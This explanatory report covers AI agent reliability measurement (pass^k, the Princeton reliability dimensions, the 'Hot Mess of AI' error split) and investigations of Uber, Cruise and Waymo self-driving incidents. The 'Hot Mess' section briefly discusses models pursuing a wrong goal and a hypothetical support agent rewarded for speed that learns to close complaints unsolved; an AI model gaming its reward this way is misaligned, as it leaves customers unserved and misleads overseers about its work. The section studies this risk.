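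Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power is a simpler way to estimate pass^8, the chance that all eight of eight runs succeed, but on average it gives too high a figure. With 8 successes in 10 runs it gives 16.8 per cent, which is correct if the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent. Over many repetitions of the ten-run test, however, the estimates would average about 29 per cent, because a lucky set of runs raises the eighth power much more than an unlucky set lowers it. More runs and more tasks are a better way to reduce noise, though even with ten runs on each of 26 tasks like this one, the standard error of pass^8 is about 6 percentage points. The test also cannot estimate pass^k directly when k is larger than n, the number of runs per task, so an airline with thousands of customers a day would have to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

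Repeated runs with one simulated customer also do not capture differences between customers. In *AgentWorld*, a test system from the payment company PayPal, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers different personalities, such as confrontational, or polite but easily distracted. On one task, the agent's pass rate was 100 per cent with some personalities and 50 per cent with others. But they ran only 19 simulations across five tasks, so a single failed run could account for the gap.

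In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues studied variation within a task. They saved the task's state at several intermediate points, then let the agent continue from each one repeatedly, eight times by default. From the worst point, only 37.5 per cent of the continuations succeeded, even though nobody had interfered with them. An agent partway through a task may therefore still be far from certain to finish it.

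### Whether more accurate agents are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They ran each task five times and set the temperature to zero where possible, so that the remaining variation would come from sources such as batching. Some models that reason at length before answering don't let users set the temperature, so those ran with their usual settings.

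The Princeton group measured reliability along four dimensions, which it drew from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | The twelve metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same types of action, the same order of actions and the same cost |
| Robustness | How much of the normal success rate remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request |
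| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the consistency of its outcomes is (2p − 1)². Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The three agents in the earlier table would score 0.36, 0.52 and 1. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three runs out of five. Customers with identical claims would get different decisions, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to lawsuits.

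Accuracy rose steadily from older to newer models. Overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order.

In the robustness tests, most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of dates and field names, but many did worse when a language model reworded the request the way a hurried person might type it. For example, a carefully worded question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Most of the leading models handled such rewording on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy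 on GAIA. People often type this way, so a test of only tidy prompts covers just part of normal use.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely than older models' did. But on GAIA, newer models were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. For most models on τ-bench, discarding the answers with the lowest confidence worked no better than discarding answers at random. A company that plans to send only the doubtful cases to a human employee needs an agent that can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

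Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. A draft standard for banks, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), similarly denies a profile to any agent that fails a minimum safety requirement, however good its average performance. The draft also ties each profile to one deployment with a stated operational design domain, and a new model or tool can void the profile.

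Part of the flat trend in the Princeton results may come from how consistency is calculated. An old model that always failed a task counts as perfectly consistent on it. If a newer model completes the task 60 per cent of the time, the consistency score drops from 1 to 0.04, even though the agent has become more useful. Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are, since an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Neither effect explains why rewording a request causes failures, because the researchers measured those failures relative to each agent's normal success rate.

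These scores do not give the probability that an agent will fail in real use. Rabanser and colleagues say that classical reliability requires a clear definition of failure, a known operational profile and fixed operating conditions, and that agents have none of these yet. They tested only two benchmarks, used one way of connecting the models to tools in each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. How much reliability is enough also depends on whether someone checks the work. They argue that an agent which completes 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant for someone who reviews its output, but is unacceptable if it works alone.

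### Consistent errors and erratic ones

pass^k shows how often an agent fails at least once, but not whether its failures resemble each other. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, most of them working at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, asked whether more capable models will fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

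error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the correct answer, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

In their programming experiment, they ran agents 30 times on each of 500 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark and recorded which automatic checks the finished code passed. If the code passes a check with probability q, the error on that check is 1 − q, which is the sum of bias², (1 − q)², and variance, q(1 − q). Variance's share of the error is therefore q.

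| Pass rate on one check | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The variance share is the probability, across many checks, that a new run would pass a check the agent has just failed. When the share is high, trying again often helps.

Hägele and colleagues applied similar splits to two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and to questions about AI safety. In one of the most variable examples, they asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and it switched between two opposite answers in almost every sample.

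The clearest result is that the variance share rose with the length of reasoning. The researchers grouped questions by how much a model wrote before answering, and they found this rise in every model they tested. Models write more on harder questions, so to separate length from difficulty, the researchers also compared shorter and longer runs on the same question. The longer runs had a clearly higher variance share, though accuracy was almost the same in both groups. They found the same pattern in the programming tasks, where they measured length by the number of actions the agent took.

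Model size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the share of error due to variance fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose because bias shrank faster than variance, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

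Researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models ended closer to that point on average, but a greater share of their remaining error was random variation. They seemed to learn to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to follow a steady path to it.

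Using 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers to the same question cut the variance to about 1/E of that of a single answer but left the bias unchanged. Similarly, a vote among copies of a model cannot correct an error that they share. Agents can rarely use averaging, because once an agent has taken an action such as cancelling a customer's flight, it cannot go back and average that run with others.

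### Objections to the variance share

Hägele and colleagues conclude that highly capable AI systems will sometimes misbehave unpredictably, causing something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second.

One problem with the measure is that a model can become more "incoherent" by improving. In the table above, the variance is the same at pass rates of 10 and 90 per cent, but its share of the error rises from 10 to 90 per cent because the bias has almost disappeared. The researchers acknowledge that a model can have fewer errors and a higher variance share, but a reader who sees only the share could easily mistake a rise in it for growing disorder. This weakens the results on model size in particular.

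The choice of tasks matters even more for the claim about wrong goals. A model that had learned the wrong goal would show high bias, but these tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training objectives matched them reasonably well. They accept that if developers specify the objective badly, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. For example, a support agent rewarded for closing complaints quickly might learn to close them unsolved, and a more capable agent would do so more consistently. The experiments didn't include such a reward, so they can't show how common this failure will be.

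The variance term can also include systematic failures. For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of example questions and drew three answers with each. If one set always led a model to the wrong answer, that set would be a triggering condition for a systematic failure, but the calculation would count the difference between sets as variance. The same would happen if a model behaved badly only for a certain kind of user and the test mixed several kinds. Separating the variation between sets from the variation within each set would show how much of the variance was due to chance.

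Varied answers also don't rule out a stable aim. For the open-ended safety questions, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far apart the lists were. Two people who want the same thing may argue for it in different ways, and their answers would then be far apart.

The objection about arithmetic does not undermine the result on reasoning length, because accuracy hardly differed between the shorter and longer runs on the same question. The result comes from models released in the first half of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. If the result still holds, a company that tests an agent only on short tasks will overestimate how consistently the agent handles long ones.

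## Two self-driving car crashes: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Researchers can't repeat a real crash to count failures, as they can with a test task, but a self-driving car records what its sensors detect and what its software calculates, so investigators can work out where the process went wrong. Investigators have done this in unusual detail for two crashes. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its lane. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. Investigators found no broken part in either car. Both failures were systematic, and people's actions on the road triggered them.

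### How the Uber car lost track of Herzberg

Shortly before 10 p.m., the car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, the speed limit. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was crossing from the median, 380 feet from the nearest pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a timeline of the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

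The software used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary.

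Each time the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate a velocity, so after each change it couldn't tell that the object was moving. This happened repeatedly as Herzberg walked towards the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
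| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the software could use some of the pedestrian's earlier positions, but the goal it assumed for her still made it predict a path along the lane instead of across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer past her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

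The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to where she crossed, because Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. If the software had classified her as a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted her path from her measured speed. But it did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crossing might want to cross the road.

### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it used the second to let the software check the hazard and look for another path, or to let the employee take over. The car did not alert the employee when the delay began.

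When it ended, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Uber had capped the deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

By the time the emergency began, Uber's limits on braking mattered more than the one-second delay. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact at that moment. If it had started to brake at once within those limits, the braking force would still have been building up when the car hit her at roughly 35 mph. Uber later let the braking force build up faster, raising the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Both estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

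The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system avoided her in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

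### The employee in the driver's seat

Uber relied mainly on the employee to act in an emergency, but phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. It named the employee's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes.

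Blaming one employee's phone use does not address how well anyone could do this job. That employee had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB cites research showing that people watch an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. The human and the software are therefore not independent safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software mishandles one hazard in a thousand and a supervisor misses one in a hundred. If these failures were independent, the software and supervisor would both fail once in 100,000 hazards. If the supervisor looks away a third of the time, both fail about once in 3,000. If better software also makes the supervisor less attentive, some of the improvement is lost.

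Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers caught 18 test drivers breaking the rule against using phones, although they seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. Standards writers would call this a foreseeable misuse. In autumn 2017 Uber nevertheless removed the second employee from each car, partly to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, still had two employees in each car.

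### Whether anyone could have foreseen the crossing

Herzberg's crossing was unusual in some ways. She broke Arizona law by walking in front of a car whose headlights she could have seen, and tests found enough methamphetamine in her blood to impair her judgement. The median had signs against crossing there.

People often cross roads away from crossings, and people at Uber knew this. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to teach new drivers to watch for jaywalkers, but the company left jaywalking out of the software's assumptions about where people want to go.

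It would have been harder to foresee that the software would keep reclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle. But the engineers could have guarded against this without foreseeing it, by making the software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class was uncertain. Uber made this change after the crash. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is poor evidence of how the new software would handle a different surprise, because the engineers already knew how this crash had happened. It does suggest that Uber could have built the missing behaviour earlier.

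### San Francisco: two impacts in three seconds

Most of the public evidence on the second crash comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) commissioned both and filed them with a California regulator. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two documents and judged the car's design more harshly.

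At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a traffic light. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and its driver later fled. She tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet onto its roof and landed about 21 feet ahead of the Cruise car, in its lane. The Cruise car reached her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel ran over her.

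The Cruise car tracked the pedestrian correctly until shortly after the Nissan hit her, then repeatedly lost track of her. Before the collision, its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that might meet, but it checked these paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route, not for a collision between her and the Nissan.

Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting her, the Cruise car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. It sent the brake command about half a second too late. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car might have done so even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, which left 2.1 seconds to notice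 the collision and start braking. That is very little time for a person, since Exponent allows two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. A computer should need less, and Koopman points out that the industry promotes its cars partly on their superhuman reactions.

Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up earlier, when the woman first crossed its lane. It went from 5.5 to 13.5 mph during those 2.6 seconds because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. A slower car would also have had more time to respond to what happened next.

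### Why the car pulled over

The car stopped completely 1.78 seconds after it hit her. About a twentieth of a second later it drove off again to pull over.

The car was carrying out a fallback, a response that designers prepare for when something goes wrong. A fallback is meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes another crash less likely. After a scrape in a middle lane, pulling over is often sensible because other drivers may hit a stationary car. Cruise's software was supposed to choose between pulling over and making an emergency stop based on the type of collision.

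Two errors caused the wrong response. The software located the impact using its latest estimate of the woman's position, which was wrong because she was so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar. The software therefore registered a collision with the side of the car, for which it was programmed to pull over. Even then, the car need not have moved, since it was already in the outermost lane. But its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's location as a place to stop.

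Better recognition of pedestrians alone would not have solved this problem, because the software needed to locate her. Exponent found that after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it made no difference that it had stopped classifying her as one. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

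The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because her body was holding it back and one wheel was turning faster than the others, which the software registered as a fault. Without that fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

### Help that arrived too late

Nobody was in the Cruise car, but contractors in Arizona could connect to it remotely. They had sound and video within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One contractor later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The contractors had no time to intervene because of how Cruise had designed the system, unlike the supervisor in Tempe, who had time to act but was not watching.

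Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a pedestrian, the car should not have moved again without the remote team's permission. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) names a safety driver in the car as another measure that could have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash is a reason to doubt that safety drivers protect against sudden hazards, but keeping the car stopped after a collision is an easier task. A person in the seat would have felt the impact, and Exponent says an alert driver would have investigated before driving on.

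A car that has just hit something should need strong evidence that nobody is underneath before it moves. City officials were already angry with Cruise because its cars had obstructed emergency crews and blocked traffic, and cars that waited for permission to move after every bump would cause more obstruction. A stopped car might also be in danger, for example on a railway crossing. But these problems are usually small compared with driving over someone.

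### A common act and a rare chain

The Tempe crash began with something Uber's test drivers saw routinely. Having someone walk a bicycle across a closed track in front of the car might have exposed the fault. Uber already owned dummies for such tests.

No similarly obvious test would have reproduced the San Francisco crash. It happened only because a pedestrian stopped in the road, a driver hit her without braking, the impact threw her into the next lane, she landed in the lidar's blind spot, and the map contained an error. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, this was the first injury to a pedestrian involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. Cruise employees told the law firm that it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to keep track of the woman, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". They were probably right that nobody would have written down this exact sequence in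 advance.

Koopman replies that a robotaxi has to cope with trouble that other people cause. The events in the chain were also less unusual separately than together. Drivers hit pedestrians, maps contain mistakes, and a car's body hides things close to it. There are far too many combinations of such events to test them all, but a rule to stay still after hitting a person would have worked for many of them, however the person got there. The car would still have needed to detect the impact, which it did, but not to work out correctly which part of it had struck the pedestrian.

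The fallback therefore deserves more criticism than the failure to predict the woman's fall. A fallback usually starts after something unexpected has happened, when the software's model of the car's surroundings may be wrong. Cruise's fallback relied on the software correctly locating both the point of impact and the edge of the lane.

### What became of the two programmes

Uber stopped all road tests the day after Herzberg's death, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph. Each car again carried two employees, and a camera-based system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed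 the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking would only lessen an impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also set up a separate safety department, which it had lacked. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the whole self-driving division to Aurora, a self-driving company.

On 24 October, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged in its summary of the order that one reason was its failure to disclose the dragging. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging by the morning after the crash. Managers who met regulators that day tried to play them the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise meant to deceive anyone, though the firm interviewed only Cruise's employees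 and contractors, not the officials.

Cruise then paused all its driving in the United States, including cars with people at the wheel, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It also recalled its driverless cars to change how their software responds to a collision. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive had resigned and that Cruise had dismissed nine other executives and cut 24 per cent of its jobs. Cruise later put some cars back on the road with safety drivers, but GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

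## Waymo cars, stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes, 2025–2026

Uber checked its corrected software against a simulation of the Tempe crash. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has since tried out corrections on public roads in thousands of driverless taxis. In 2025 and 2026 these cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes. Waymo changed its software after each series of incidents, but similar incidents followed.

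### A video from Atlanta and cameras in Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm, which the driver extends while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, reports in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the car stopped, then steered around the bus's front corner and crossed in front of it near children who were getting off. The car then drove away past the extended stop sign on the other side. Waymo said the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (Korosec, 2025).

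NHTSA had only one media report when it opened an investigation on 17 October. But the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo cars had also passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The city's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, but no bus driver had reported a Waymo, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025). The district searched its videos only after it heard about what had happened in Atlanta. Its lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025).

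The bus drivers' silence is easy to understand, because even a driver who noticed a Waymo passing illegally would have had little reason to suspect a pattern. At 1.5 violations a week across 519 buses, a Waymo would illegally pass any one bus about once in 346 school weeks, or nearly ten school years. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), human drivers illegally pass the same buses a little over 7,000 times a year, which works out to 13 or 14 times per bus.

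### The recall and its stated cause

Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied that five of the 19 violations had happened after that letter, including one where a student was still in the road. Waymo installed the updates in stages and did not finish until 17 November, so these five violations are weaker evidence against the updates than they seem.

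On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the corrected software. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect involved an existing feature designed to keep Waymo's cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

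Each part seems reasonable on its own. A taxi should make room for a bus that is trying to move, and engineers should improve their predictions. The failure came from the combination, so a test of either part alone could easily have missed it. Waymo's remedy stops the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether the violations were an old problem that Waymo had missed or a new one. He argues that if the problem was new, the millions of miles Waymo's cars had already driven were weak evidence of their safety around school buses, because the cars were running different software then. The recall report suggests that much of the problem was new.

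But the stated cause cannot explain every violation, so Waymo had probably repaired only one of several causes. Atlanta's schools told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release. Austin's count begins in the first week of classes, when most cars did not yet have that release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, while Austin alone had found 19 violations by 20 November. The car in Atlanta that could not detect the signals also had a different problem from a car that detected them and moved anyway.

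### After the fix

Shepardson (2025) reported in *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* that the next violation in Austin came on 1 December. Early that month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and the company spent four hours there with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total, and on 23 January the NTSB, which had investigated the Tempe crash, opened its own investigation.

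The violation count through mid-January does not clearly show that the November update helped. It rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, which, allowing for about three weeks of holidays, is one violation per school week compared with 1.5 before. If violations arrive independently, there is roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing so few even with no improvement. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in early March that the district had issued 25 tickets since August, only one more than the January count. At the old rate, the count would have risen by about ten over those weeks. Something had improved by then, though Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports a further violation on 25 March, while children were boarding.

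On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. Opening the query does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the agency said it acted because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a statement printed in The Straits Times's *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

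Austin's violations cannot account for this majority, because most of them came before the remedy was complete. NHTSA must therefore know of many incidents elsewhere, or of incidents that nobody ticketed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's filing withholds the total number of incidents as confidential.

The weekly rate could also have fallen even though most of the incidents came after the remedy. If NHTSA's count runs from mid-September 2025, when the defective release reached most cars, to early November 2026, it covers about nine school weeks before the remedy was fully rolled out and roughly 35 after. Equal numbers of incidents in the two periods would then mean that the weekly rate had fallen by about three quarters. The regulator's statement is good evidence that the remedy did not fully fix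 the problem, but it does not show that the remedy was useless.

Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a citation requires a witness or a camera, and a police force willing to write the ticket. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first event it traced to the defect, which happened on 22 September 2025 and led to no citation. A year without tickets would be good evidence in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but much weaker evidence in a city without them. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

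### The morning of 12 January 2026

One violation had a cause that changing the prediction software would not have removed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it, based partly on video.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The road has two lanes in each direction and a turning lane, with no divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

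Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee who advises the car but doesn't drive it. A fourth human driver passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the driver behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by people, and there was no collision.

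The NTSB has not said why the assistant gave that answer, and its investigation continues. The question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so "No" could be a reply to either.

The passing cars may also have misled the assistant, the software or both. Moving traffic usually means that nobody has to stop, and people rely on this constantly, for example when they follow the car in front through a confusing junction. How far it can mislead depends on whether the other drivers judged for themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's sensor data gives a 99 per cent probability that a bus's signals are active, and that human drivers pass a bus 99 per cent of the time when its signals are inactive and 10 per cent of the time when they are active. Three drivers pass the bus.

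| How the software treats the three drivers | Probability that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 99% |
| As one piece of evidence, because the second and third followed the first | 91% |
| As three independent pieces of evidence | 9% |

Software that treats the drivers' choices as independent would calculate that the signals are almost certainly off. But if one cause, such as impatience in a queue, moved all three drivers, their agreement adds little evidence, just as agreement among copies of a program adds little when the copies share a mistake. No public evidence shows that Waymo's software calculates this way, but a system that learns from human driving or predicts what people will do has to allow for the many drivers who illegally pass stopped school buses.

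### A human fallback with its own error rate

Asking a person for help when a car is unsure is often the safe choice, but the person also makes mistakes, and those mistakes limit how low the combined error rate can go. Suppose the software alone would wrongly pass one stopped bus in 1,000. Its engineers then make it ask for help at one bus in ten, which eliminates the software's own errors. If the people it asks wrongly tell the car to proceed in one case out of a hundred, the violation rate is still 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000.

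However, the violations would be different, and some would involve cars that had already stopped correctly. On 12 January, for example, the car would have obeyed the law if it had waited. The assistant in Austin had time to prevent harm, unlike the contractors who connected to the Cruise car in San Francisco, but the assistant's answer caused a stopped car to move.

A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the taxi past a place where children are crossing instead of delaying it by perhaps a minute. Waymo could therefore require more evidence for moving than for waiting, for example by having two assistants agree before the car moves. This would help less if both looked at the same blurred picture. The car could also keep checking the stop arms with its own sensors and cancel the permission if they are still out.

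In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA had already asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about the industry's use of remote assistants.

### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Road crews often close freeway lanes or ramps for work and mark the closures with signs and cones. Within six months, Waymo's cars were driving into such closures.

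| Date in 2026 | Place | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | One drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | The same happened five times in one day |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 5 November | US Route 101, near Burlingame | Three entered an active construction closure |
| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | One tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic |

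After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so a list of them could help even a car that misread a sign. The seven incursions in the Bay Area happened a month later. In *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that during a ride in May, there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential area.

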